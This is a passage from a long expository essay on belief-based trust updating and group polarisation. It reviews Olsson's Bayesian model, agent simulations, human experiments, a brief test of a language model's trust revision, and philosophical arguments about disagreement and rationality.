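The researchers then simulated eight populations of 400 agents, who talked in pairs about five issues and followed the rule that is best for one learner with one teacher. Opinions and trust were random at the start, but by the end each population had split into two camps. Members of the same camp agreed with and trusted each other, while members of opposite camps disagreed and distrusted each other almost completely.

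Reversal probably helps explain why there were only two camps. If two agents both learn the opposite of what a third tells them, they become more like each other.

But because starting trust was random, about half the agents' opinions of each other were distrustful from the beginning. Like those of Pallavicini and colleagues, the simulations therefore don't show that agents who initially trusted each other would learn not to. In other simulations, Caticha and colleagues made agents more tolerant, so that every message seemed closer to their own view than it was. When enough agents were tolerant, trust became widespread and the population reached a consensus.

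The paper is mainly about prejudice. Its model gives each agent one of two meaningless labels and makes some agents more tolerant of messages from others with the same label. When this bias is common enough, trust divides along the labels, and opinions sometimes do too. Unbiased populations can also split, so the labels aren't necessary for a split.

#### Tests on a language model

Caticha and colleagues also tested whether the rule describes a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. They used gpt-5.6-luna and did not retrain it, so any change in its answers came from the text they gave it.

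The first experiment measured how far a statement from another analyst shifted the model's opinion. The model answered questions about fictional archives, such as which of two invented canal locks opened earlier. The researchers gave it six records, which favoured one answer or the other to varying degrees, and told it how many of 20 earlier questions the analyst had answered correctly, from none to all 20. They then added records against the model's answer until its answer changed, both with and without the analyst's statement. The difference in the number of records needed showed the size and direction of the shift. Of 550 shifts, 94.7 per cent were in the direction the rule predicted.

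The second experiment measured changes in trust. The model gave its opinion on a low-stakes question, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. It then read earlier statements by another agent, some agreeing with it and some disagreeing, and estimated the probability that this agent's judgement was sound. The researchers compared this estimate with one that also took into account a new statement by the agent. Of 712 changes in trust, 86.0 per cent went in the predicted direction, generally up after agreement and down after disagreement.

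The two experiments test different parts of the mechanism. In the first, the model had reason to distrust some analysts because it knew their records. In the second, it had to judge an agent by whether the agent agreed with it, but the researchers did not measure whether the model's own opinion changed. Neither shows the model learning to distrust a source through disagreement and then believing the opposite of what that source says. The researchers did not test a population of language models, so it is unknown whether such a population would split like the simulated agents.

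### What depends on Olsson's rule

| Model | Where distrust comes from | Can evidence reverse? | Must people differ at the start? | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson's rule, as Hahn and colleagues used it in 2024 | Learned from a source's reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| O'Connor and Weatherall | Set by the current distance between credences | In one version | Yes, if everyone sees all the data | Yes |
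| Bounded confidence (2002) | Set by a fixed cutoff | No | Yes | No |
| Gentzkow and colleagues | Learned by comparison with one's own reasoning | Yes, but people usually avoid sources they distrust this much | Yes, in their biases | Yes |
| Caticha and colleagues | Random at first, then learned from agreement | Yes | They did in the simulations | No |

A lasting split doesn't require reversal, because it is enough for people to stop listening to those who could correct them.

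Olsson's rule is more useful for explaining how distrust begins. Of the five models in the table, only his has been shown to divide people who start with the same beliefs, the same trust and no bias. O'Connor and Weatherall's rule might also do this if colleagues saw different data, because the colleagues' credences would drift apart and their trust in each other would fall. But O'Connor and Weatherall tested only groups in which everyone sees every result.

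## Whether people revise trust this way

Olsson's rule can divide people who start out alike, but this matters outside the simulations only if people follow something like it. They would have to trust a source less after it says something unexpected, give less weight to its next claim, and eventually treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. There is fairly good evidence that unexpected claims reduce trust and that this affects how people weigh later claims. The evidence for the last step is weaker, and most of it concerns sources that people already had other reasons to distrust.

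### Unexpected claims

Collins and colleagues described six sources to 131 people, mostly recruited through email lists at a Swedish university, and asked them to rate each source's reliability from 0 to 10. One source was Michael, who was a clinical nurse specialist in some versions and a drug addict in others. Participants then read a claim by Michael and rated him again. Some read that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read that valium is.

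Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. Dividing an average change by its standard deviation gives an *effect size*, which lets readers compare experiments that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect sizes here were 0.49 for the rise and 0.82 for the fall.

Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Expected claims again raised trust, with an effect size of 0.56. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20 points, an effect size of 0.18. The data were compatible with anything from a moderate fall in trust to a slight rise.

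This weaker result may be partly what Olsson's rule predicts. In companion experiments, people from the same two pools rated how convincing the claims were. The unexpected claims scored 2.96 out of 10 in the Swedish sample and 4.31 on Mechanical Turk, so they were less unexpected in the repeat. If these ratings were credences of 0.30 and 0.43, and trust were otherwise the same, the rule would predict that trust would fall about a third as much in the repeat as in the Swedish sample.

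Asking people to rate a source may prompt them to think about reliability, so Collins and colleagues ran a further experiment, with 416 people, that never mentioned reliability. Participants imagined overhearing a man make either an expected or an unexpected claim. He then told them something on another subject, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. They found this second claim more convincing when the first had been expected, by 0.64 points out of 10 (an effect size of 0.38). They had apparently formed an opinion of the man without being asked and used it to judge what he said next.

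A control group heard only the second claim. People who had first heard an unexpected claim rated the second one 0.56 points lower than the control group did, while those who had first heard an expected claim rated it only 0.09 points higher. Collins and colleagues treat both comparisons as inconclusive. They also describe the lower rating as suggestive of anti-reliability, but ordinary discounting would produce it too. The control group had no special reason to doubt the source, so anyone who trusted the source less should have rated the claim lower. To show anti-reliability, the rating would have to fall below what people would have given the claim if nobody had asserted it.

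### When other sources agree

A source who makes an implausible claim may later get support from others. The Bovens–Hartmann model predicts that trust in the source will then fall and recover. Suppose a hearer has a credence of 0.3 in a claim and thinks each of three independent sources has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. An unreliable source answers as if by tossing a coin. If all three affirm the claim in turn, exact updating gives these values:

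| Reports heard | Credence in the claim | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested this prediction in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that three economists, interviewed one after another, were certain that the British stock market would crash within six months. In the first experiment, participants initially put the probability of a crash at 0.32 on average and rated economists' reliability at 0.60.

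After the first economist spoke, participants trusted her less but thought a crash was more likely. When the other two agreed with her, their trust in her rose again. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect, was about 11,000 for the fall in trust and over 100 billion for the recovery. This is strong evidence that trust changed, but it doesn't measure how large the changes were. The second experiment found the same pattern, as did an earlier one with another 100 people, reported in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018).

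Unlike the agents in Laputa, the participants revised their trust in the first economist after she stopped speaking, and ended up trusting all three about equally. This is closer to joint updating, but the researchers asked about her again after each report, which may have prompted participants to reconsider her.

If people do this in ordinary life, they can recover from distrust in a way that the simulated agents cannot. Anna might trust her acquaintance again if several people she trusted confirmed what he said. But she would need to have such people around her who were independent of him.

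The participants also took independence into account. When they learned that all three economists had studied at the same school, they lowered both their belief in a crash and their trust in the economists, especially if the school had a bad reputation. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In one experiment, people gave less weight to a plane crash investigator's report if its author had already read another investigator's report. Two other studies of people who copy each other mostly found no such adjustment. Copying causes the double counting in Laputa, so it is unclear how much double counting real people would avoid.

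### Learning from feedback

People may be able to learn that a source is unreliable, but only with more information than their own opinions provide. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people learn this when they can check the source. Participants imagined living on a planet where one of two policies, blue or green, was better in each round. A news station showed them the opinions of five experts, and they reported how confident they were in each policy.

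There were four stations:

- The experts at the helpful station were each right 75 per cent of the time.
- Those at the random station were right half the time.
- Those at the opposite station were anti-reliable, each being right 25 per cent of the time.
- Those at the slanted station endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better, but also half the time when green was better.

In the first experiment, 123 Americans learned the right answer after every round. After 28 rounds with the opposite station, they had learned, on average, to believe the reverse of what its experts said. The published statistics imply an effect size of about 1.5. By the end, participants were almost as accurate with this station as with the helpful one. They also partly corrected for the slanted station, though many did not notice its slant.

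For feedback, the 111 people in the second experiment saw the opinions of five independent experts, each right 75 per cent of the time, instead of the right answer. At first, the opposite station misled them so often that they did worse than chance. By the end, they reversed its reports only slightly, with an effect size of about 0.34. On average, they did not correct for the slanted station, and they still gave some weight to the random one.

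People can therefore treat a source as anti-reliable and benefit from it, at least when they regularly learn the truth. But these experiments involved outcome-based trust updating, or something close to it. In the second experiment, the majority view among the independent experts was right about 90 per cent of the time, yet after 28 rounds people were only beginning to reverse the opposite station's reports. Someone who has only her own opinion to go on might take even longer, unless she is very sure of it. Participants also started out fairly trusting. In the model that best fitted their answers in the first experiment, their initial trust averaged 0.60.

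### Does a report ever count against itself?

Reversal should be easiest to find with sources people already distrust. In another pair of experiments, Collins and colleagues asked people how convincing a claim was, told them who had made it, and asked again. People found claims more convincing when the source was reliable, such as the nurse, and less convincing when it was unreliable, such as the drug addict. With unreliable sources, ratings fell by 0.72 points out of 10 among 99 people in the first sample (effect size 0.49) and by 1.73 points among 79 people in the second (effect size 1.08).

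These results fit Olsson's model better than the Bovens–Hartmann model, which does not allow reversal. But they may not show reversal, because participants first rated a claim without a source and may have assumed that an ordinary, reasonably informed person had made it. Learning that a drug addict had made it would remove that assumption and lower their ratings, even if they thought the addict's opinion was worthless rather than evidence against the claim.

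*Processing political misinformation*, a study of statements that Donald Trump made while campaigning for president, has a similar result and the same problem. Democrats believed a statement less when the researchers attributed it to Trump than when they gave no source, and Republicans who supported him believed it more. Researchers could run a cleaner test by asking people how likely a claim was before anyone had asserted it, perhaps by having them choose between the claim and its opposite.

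#### Bias instead of anti-reliability

People may also explain disagreement in a way that does not lead to reversal. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, consider a politician who has repeatedly defended her party's disastrous policies. You would expect her to praise a successful party policy too, because she praises everything the party does. If you thought she was anti-reliable, you would expect her to criticise it.

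In their model, as in Claveau's, a hearer who is sure that a source is completely biased ignores it. If people see their opponents as biased rather than anti-reliable, growing distrust would stop them learning from each other but would not push them further apart.

Young and de‐Wit tested the model on 145 British participants, who read conversations about government policies in an imaginary country. One character told another what a source had said about a policy, and participants judged what the listener should now believe. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.61. People were more persuaded when a source spoke against its own side, such as when a supporter of the opposition praised a government policy. A model that gives each source a single reliability cannot explain this effect.

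### Backfire

The best-known evidence for something like reversal outside the laboratory comes from attempts to correct false beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions included a correction, and conservatives who read it were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. This strengthening of a false belief after a correction became known as the *backfire effect*.

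Larger studies then mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backfire in three survey experiments, although they chose conditions that should have favoured it.

Similarly, *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* notes that telling people how many scientists agree about climate change has repeatedly shifted their attitudes and, in several cases, brought political opponents closer together.

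One exception looks a lot like reversal. For *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) gave Americans and Australians information about the scientific consensus on climate change, and a small number of American conservatives moved away from the scientists' view. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network to the answers and used it to attribute this shift to active distrust of climate scientists. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* explains the reasoning: if these people think the information is fraudulent, the apparent need for fraud is further evidence that the scientists are wrong. But that paper attributes the response to conservatives in general, which overstates a result about a small group.

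A related experiment suggests that the information can also lower trust. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a consensus message raised trust in climate scientists overall, compared with misinformation alone, but trust fell among strong supporters of free markets. People with that outlook tend to doubt climate change, so we would expect this drop if people update trust based on their beliefs. But the researchers grouped people by their support for free markets, which is only a rough guide to how likely they thought the scientists' claim was to be true.

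The large studies are evidence against backfire as a normal response to correction. They are weaker evidence against Olsson's rule, which predicts reversal only for hearers whose mean trust is below one half. Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.30 in a correction, and nine hearers in ten trust its source at 0.65 while the tenth trusts it at 0.40. Credence rises to 0.44 among the trusting hearers and falls to 0.22 among the distrustful ones, but the average still rises to 0.42. An average for a whole political party could similarly hide a distrustful minority whose credence fell. To find such people, researchers would have to measure trust in the source before the correction.

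### Moving apart on the same evidence

Even if individual corrections rarely backfire, people could still diverge after seeing conflicting evidence. The usual example is Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment, but it had only 48 participants, all students, and measured change by asking them how much their opinions had shifted since the start. People may misjudge how their opinions have changed, and Henderson and Gebharter mention two later papers that criticised the method.

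Young and colleagues write that attitudes have rarely polarised in later experiments of this kind, and cite four of them. But Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *When do populations polarize?*, write that many experiments, though not all, have found polarisation. People with strong opinions may also not change them at all. In *Contested science*, most participants already had firm views about climate change, and few changed them after reading evidence. Most were initially neutral about nanotechnology and formed a view only in response to the evidence.

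Young and colleagues think the uneven results would make sense if people diverge only when they already have different opinions of the sources. The earlier experiments did not measure these opinions. To test one such difference, the team ran a preregistered experiment, publishing its predictions and analysis plan in advance.

The 351 British participants read about politicians accused of scandals such as tax evasion. One group of three commentators said the politician was guilty, and another group of three said the politician was innocent. The commentators in one group had similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while those in the other differed in all three. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 before and after each group's testimony.

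The more varied group was more persuasive, moving beliefs 9.3 points towards its view, compared with 3.9 for the more uniform group. The effect size of this difference was 0.59. Participants therefore ended up closer to whichever view the varied group held:

| More varied group | Average change in belief that the politician was guilty | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Those who said "guilty" | +2.9 | 0.26 |
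| Those who said "innocent" | −8.0 | 0.58 |

The same six opinions moved beliefs in opposite directions, depending on how the researchers described the people who held them. This is direct evidence that different views of sources can make people diverge. But the researchers supplied the descriptions, and every participant saw both versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people on two sides of a real dispute form different views of the same sources, or that their existing beliefs cause them to.

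Young and colleagues suggest this could happen because commentators who all rely on the same information are more likely to be wrong together than commentators who investigate separately. If a group unanimously says something you think is false, you therefore have reason to suspect that its members aren't independent. Democrats and Republicans would each come to see the other side as repeating a party line. This would be belief-based trust updating applied to a whole group, but Young and colleagues knew of no study testing whether partisans see their opponents this way.

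### Motivated reasoning or different trust

Partisans do at least trust their own side more. Burdea, Minozzi and Woon, in *Fact Polarization*, asked Americans to estimate how many out of 100 Democrats, and how many out of 100 Republicans, had correctly judged whether factual statements were true. One statement was that under half of state prisoners had been convicted of violent crimes. The researchers chose statements on which the two parties had been equally accurate, but participants thought their own party was about 9 percentage points more accurate.

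A gap of this size would cause reversal only if trust in the other side was already close to one half. If a Democrat trusted Democrats at 0.65 and Republicans at 0.56, a Democrat's report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and a Republican's 1.3. Both ratios are above 1, so she would still move towards what either of them reported.

The gap also has two possible explanations. People may trust the other party less because its claims seem false to them, or because they want those claims to be false. Burdea and colleagues note that the existing evidence on divided beliefs fits both motivated reasoning and differing trust. Suppose a hearer's odds on a claim fall by a fifth after a source reports that the claim is true. She may sincerely put the source's reliability at 0.44, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Or she may think the source is fairly good but have talked herself out of an unwelcome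 conclusion. Her credences before and after the report would be the same in both cases.

Measuring trust as well helps only up to a point, because people's wishes can distort their trust too. Burdea and colleagues found that the best predictor of the gap was how coldly people felt towards the other party. They found little consistent evidence that knowledge of the other party mattered. This favours a role for emotion, but causation could also run the other way, since people may dislike those they think are always wrong.

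Experiments on unpolitical subjects, such as whether valium cures coughs, show that people can revise trust even when they have little at stake. But a stock market crash is both unlikely and unwelcome, so either could explain why participants had less trust in the economist who predicted one. A better test would compare two claims that people think equally unlikely, one welcome and one unwelcome. If people revise trust based only on their beliefs, trust should fall by the same amount for both.

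Earlier studies had mixed together people's party and their prior beliefs about the climate. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) separated the two in *Reasoning about climate change*. They also varied how much participants could think while judging arguments about global warming, by using time pressure or giving them a second task. More thinking made participants' judgements fit their own prior beliefs better. It did not increase the effect of party once the researchers had accounted for those beliefs, as it should have if people use reasoning to defend their party. This is what one would expect if people judge arguments by plausibility. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because motives may have shaped the prior beliefs.

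### Following the whole loop

No experiment described here has followed the whole process in a group, from the first disagreement to a lasting split. Young and de‐Wit's second study, a preregistered experiment with 724 people, came closest, though it tested only one source. Participants read about Rob, who learned from neutral experts whether a tax policy had helped or harmed the economy. He then saw a newspaper's claim about that policy and, later, its claim about a crime policy on which he had no other evidence. Participants judged how biased and how expert Rob should think the newspaper was, and how far he should believe its second claim. Young and de‐Wit report that their model predicted changes in both beliefs and opinions of the source. But participants judged what someone else should think, and they saw only two claims.

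Experiments this short could easily miss reversal. Anna's credence rose after the acquaintance's first two posts and fell only after the third. Collins and colleagues used at most two claims from each source, and Madsen and colleagues had each economist speak once. Even if the participants had followed Olsson's rule exactly, many would not have heard enough to start distrusting a source they had trusted.

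A full test would put people in networks and let them exchange messages about a claim they could not check. The researchers would record everyone's credence and trust after each message. They would also need a comparison group that kept its trust fixed, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but harder with people. Telling participants how reliable each source is might keep their trust fixed, provided they believed what they were told even when a source kept contradicting them.

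## Whether such polarisation is rational

A test like that would show whether people come to distrust sources in this way, but not whether they are making a mistake when they do. Olsson explains why the second question matters. If people end up on the wrong side of a dispute only because they reason badly, we could reduce polarisation by teaching them to reason better. He thinks polarisation can be rational, and his argument comes down to four premises:

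1. Rational people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. When they cannot check a source against outcomes, the plausibility of its reports is evidence about its reliability.
3. A source may be systematically wrong, and rational people allow for this.
4. People who follow these rules can end up in opposed camps.

If all four are true, everyone in a polarised group may be rational. Olsson uses "rational" to mean coherent, so in his sense someone can be badly wrong about a source and still be rational, as long as their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

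### Bayes' rule and the simulated agents

The simulated agents update step by step, so they only approximate Bayes' rule. Their behaviour shows at most that people who use a convenient approximation to the rule polarise. This is weaker than Olsson's 2013 conclusion that "ideally rational inquirers" polarise.

Someone defending the stronger conclusion can still point to exact reasoners, who move apart if they start with different trust in a source or disagree about several claims that the same source reports on. But these splits come from the opinions people started with, and Bayes' rule does not determine whether those opinions were reasonable.

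Kevin Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation must be irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions. If you can foresee that the evidence will make you more confident of something, you should already be more confident of it.

This does not count against Mary, from Olsson's example of two people listening to one source. Her credence in the claim is 0.75 and her mean trust in the source is 0.54. She therefore gives a probability of 0.52 to hearing that the claim is true, which would raise her credence to 0.779, and 0.48 to hearing that it is false, which would lower it to 0.719. Weighted by their probabilities, these two possible credences average exactly 0.75. Mary can't predict that she will become more certain, although an observer who knows that the source always says "true" can.

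The problem arises for people who can foresee how their own beliefs will shift. Dorst drops the standard assumptions and argues that even this predictable polarisation can be rational.

### Holding a disputed belief against the person who disputes it

Philosophers have discussed whether it is fair to trust someone less because he disagrees with you, mostly for disagreements between *peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about the matter. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls *Independence*. Under this principle, when you decide how much weight to give someone's opinion about a claim in order to decide whether to change your own, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion.

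Without a restriction of this kind, a person could dismiss any critic by arguing that the claim is true and the critic must therefore be wrong. Even a novice could dismiss a roomful of experts this way. In Christensen's main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident in her answer, and neither may conclude that the other made a mistake just because their answers differ.

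Elga (2006) argues for a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. You both start out thinking you are equally good judges. If it were reasonable for you to be 70 per cent confident that you were right whenever the two of you disagreed, then after 20 disagreements you could be 95 per cent confident that you had been right more often than your friend, and after 100 you could be practically certain. You would have concluded that you were the better judge without checking a single result, which Elga regards as absurd.

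Anna's distrust of her acquaintance looks similar, since all she has learned about him is that he disagrees with her, but she breaks Independence only when she weighs his second post. She weighs his first post by the trust she had before reading it, so her doubts about the vaccine claim don't affect that weight. She weighs the second by a trust of 0.545, which is lower only because she doubts the claim he is defending.

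Joint updating avoids this, because the likelihood ratio for a series of posts about one claim does not depend on the hearer's credence in that claim. For a single claim, exact Bayesian reasoning and Independence therefore lead to the same verdict, and Anna's reversal is a mistake by both standards.

#### When people disagree about many things

Distrust is easier to justify when a source speaks on several subjects. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also disagreed about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong on these related questions, so even if she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Elga accepts this reasoning, although it is belief-based trust updating in which Ann's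 disagreement with Beth on some claims lowers her trust in Beth on another.

A critic could reply that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one dispute and set it all aside. Elga answers that Ann would then lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Christensen is less sure, because Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

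Elga's position means that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them. He denies that this lets them ignore disagreement. He thinks they should still listen to opposing arguments and give considerable weight to the opinion of anyone who differs from them only a little on related questions.

Christensen also allows repeated disagreement to lower trust, and he illustrates this with almanacs. Everyone owns a different one. Of all almanacs, 99 per cent are right about 98 per cent of their entries, while the other 1 per cent come from a hopeless publisher and are right about only 1 per cent. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. You then meet a stranger whose almanac contradicts yours on one entry after another. If the entries answer yes-or-no questions and good almanacs make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives these results:

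| Disagreements so far | Probability that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Your confidence in your first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

Christensen imagines 17 disagreements, but three are enough to make you more confident of your first entry than you were before you met the stranger, even though his almanac contradicts it. This reversal involves neither an approximation nor a breach of Independence.

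This is justified because you had good reason, independent of the disputed entries, to trust your own almanac. People on both sides of a political dispute may think they have a similar reason to trust their own judgement. But if their only reason is confidence in the disputed opinions themselves, the comparison with the almanac fails.

#### Letting all the evidence count

Some philosophers reject Independence because they think the evidence behind a disputed belief should still count. Christensen discusses an example from one of them, Thomas Kelly. Two peers, Right and Wrong, study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that Right should move as far as Wrong, since only Right read the evidence correctly.

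Christensen replies that moving to 0.5 is the correct response to the disagreement, but that the disagreement is only part of what Right and Wrong have to consider. Wrong also misread the original evidence, and moving to 0.5 does not undo that mistake. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to Independence but ends by defending a revised version of it.

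Kelly's view would help show that someone who judged the evidence well and then met disagreement is rational. It can't easily show that two opposed camps are both rational if they share their evidence, because at least one has probably misread it. Both could more easily be rational on his view if they have seen different evidence, as the members of simulated groups usually have.

Independence also has less force when you know little about the other person. Christensen suggests that you should move towards someone's opinion to the extent that you have strong independent reasons to think they are as well informed as you and reason as well as you do. He gives the example of a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. You may keep your beliefs without first proving that you are sane.

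Belief-based trust updating is meant for sources whose quality is unknown, so Independence often gives a hearer only a weak reason to agree with them. This may justify her in giving their reports little weight, but not in treating those reports as evidence that the opposite is true. She can lack any reason to think a source is as reliable as she is without having a reason to think it is usually wrong.

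### How common consistently wrong sources are

Olsson says that anyone who denies that this kind of polarisation is rational must object either to belief-based updating or to taking seriously that a source may be systematically wrong. A hearer should assign some probability to a source being systematically wrong, because otherwise she could never recognise an anti-reliable source, but it is harder to say how much.

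We can see how much this matters by simplifying Anna's trust. Suppose she thinks her acquaintance is right either 75 per cent or 25 per cent of the time, and she updates step by step. If she starts out thinking one in four such people is anti-reliable, his first two posts raise her credence from 0.10 to 0.16 and then 0.17, but the third causes a reversal, lowering it to 0.14. If she starts out thinking only one in 20 is, the three posts raise her credence to 0.23, 0.40 and 0.57, and she ends up believing him.

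In this version, the outcome depends on whether she initially thinks the claim is more likely to be true than the source is to be anti-reliable. The dividing line is one anti-reliable source in ten for a claim she gives a probability of 0.10, and one in 100 for a claim she gives 0.01. If such sources are rare, a sensible starting opinion will therefore prevent reversal on moderately doubtful claims, but not on claims she thinks almost impossible.

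Recognising anti-reliable sources is useful, but the benefit is small if they are rare. Suppose one source in 20 is right 25 per cent of the time and the rest are right 75 per cent of the time. An undecided person who believes whatever a randomly chosen source tells her will be right 72.5 per cent of the time. If she could identify every anti-reliable source and believe the opposite of what it said, she would be right 75 per cent of the time.

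But whenever she mistakes a reliable source for an anti-reliable one, her chance of being right drops from 75 to 25 per cent. If she misjudged more than one in 19 reliable sources, she would do worse overall, even if she caught every anti-reliable one. She might well stay below that rate if she had a record of outcomes, but she will often exceed it when she has only her own opinion to go on, especially on subjects where that opinion is wrong.

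Failing to recognise anti-reliable sources does more harm where they are common, or where one of them has a lot of influence. If half of all sources were anti-reliable, a person who believed everything would be right only half the time. Someone who got all her news from a single propaganda outlet could be wrong about most things, even if such outlets were rare. It therefore makes sense to allow that a source may be anti-reliable, but to require more than disagreement before treating it as one.

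In Olsson's model, the hearer's starting opinions can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. Merdes and colleagues find this much influence problematic, though they accept that it breaks no rule of Bayesian reasoning, which allows any starting probability between 0 and 1.

Olsson can reply that coherence is all rationality requires. But that makes rationality very easy to achieve. Someone who began by assuming, for no reason, that every doctor was usually wrong could be perfectly coherent. Much of the initial distrust in the simulations of Pallavicini and colleagues is equally groundless, since the program assigned it at random. If rationality also requires some reason for distrusting a stranger, the simulated groups do not show that rational people polarise.

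### Evidence about one's own competence

The simulations leave little doubt that agents who follow these rules can split. But in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini and colleagues argue that following the rules is not enough to make the agents fully rational, because the agents ignore *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well one has judged other evidence.

In an example from Christensen, you take part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. There is a 50 per cent chance that your pill contained the drug. You then solve an algebra problem and feel sure of your answer. You should be less confident of it than usual, even though your taking the pill is not evidence about the problem itself and another person working on it could ignore that fact.

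Disagreement with a peer can be evidence of the same kind. Pallavicini and colleagues think that an agent who hears a surprising message from someone she regards as her equal should lose some trust in her own inquiries as well as in the speaker. They suspect that agents who did this would not become so confident in extreme views.

An exact Bayesian would already do some of what they ask. Suppose a scientist is undecided about a claim, and her trust in her instrument has the same distribution as Anna's, with a mean of 0.667. The instrument indicates that the claim is false. A colleague she knows to be right 90 per cent of the time then tells her it is true. Her credence in the claim rises to 0.82, so the instrument has probably made a mistake. Joint updating immediately lowers her trust in the instrument to 0.545, whereas step-by-step updating leaves it at 0.667 because she does not revisit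 the instrument's earlier report. The agents' failure to question their own inquiries is therefore partly a result of the approximation, not a defect of Bayesian reasoning in general.

Olsson replies that this failure can't be the root cause of polarisation. In his closed-room simulations nobody consults an outside source, so trust in one's own inquiries has no effect, yet groups still split. He also doubts that the proposed change would matter much when agents do consult outside sources, since most of their information comes from each other. He admits that this is uncertain, because Pallavicini and colleagues gave no exact rule to test.

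His reply counters their proposal. But in the closed room, the sincere speakers whose groups split distrusted each other. If Eva thinks David is usually wrong, his disagreement gives her no reason to doubt herself, so these agents had little higher-order evidence to ignore. The closed room shows that groups can split without ignoring such evidence, but not what would happen among people who regard each other as equals.

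Higher-order evidence could also affect a person's credence directly, and not only through her trust in her own inquiries. If she learns that an equal disagrees with her, she might move her credence towards 0.5, as the friends in the restaurant should. Such a rule would change the outcome even in a closed room, and Olsson's argument does not cover it.

### Whether a split can be good for the group

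Olsson also defends polarisation by its results. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, he measures a group's success by its members' average credence in the truth. This score runs from 0, when everyone is certain of the falsehood, to 1, when everyone is certain of the truth. He shows that the score can rise while the group splits.

He uses John and Mary again. After the source tells them twenty times that a true claim is true, they end up almost certain of opposite answers. He varies only their starting credences. The last column gives their average squared error, which he does not report. The final values are calculated as if both were completely certain.

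| Case | John's starting credence | Mary's starting credence | Average credence in the truth | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.31 → 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.575 → 0.5 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.425 → 0.5 | 0.44 → 0.50 |

In the third case the average rises, so Olsson concludes that a group can improve while it polarises. He is right if average credence is the correct measure. But two people who split completely always end with an average of 0.5, so the average rises whenever they initially leaned, on average, towards the falsehood. In the third case Mary's credence rises by 0.25 and John's falls by 0.10, but neither changes sides, so a vote would have the same result.

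Squared error, which counts John's large mistake more heavily, gets worse in all three cases. The improvement in the third case is also small compared with what was possible. If both had kept their trust in the source fixed at 0.66, twenty reports would have made them practically certain of the truth, and the average in that case would have risen from 0.425 to nearly 1.

Olsson calls the three cases an "existence proof", meaning they show only that such an improvement is possible. He adds that such improvement is common in larger simulations, but that finding out how common would take a more detailed study. In a result he describes as typical, average credence in the truth rose by 0.119 and the standard deviation of credences rose by 0.257.

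Again, whether that was an improvement depends on the measure. In a group that started with an average credence of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same two changes would increase the average squared error from 0.29 to 0.35.

Average credence could still be useful to someone who cares only about the group's total. A health official might prefer a population in which half the people are certain that a vaccine is safe to one in which everyone thinks it probably isn't, because at least half of the first population would get vaccinated. But Mary's greater confidence in the truth, even if it raises the average, gives John no reason to think that he has reasoned well, because he has heard the truth twenty times and become certain of the opposite.

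Merdes and colleagues also think that a rule's results can bear on whether it is rational to follow it. They suggest that the disappointing accuracy of belief-based trust updating and its tendency to polarise groups are both reasons to doubt that it is rational.
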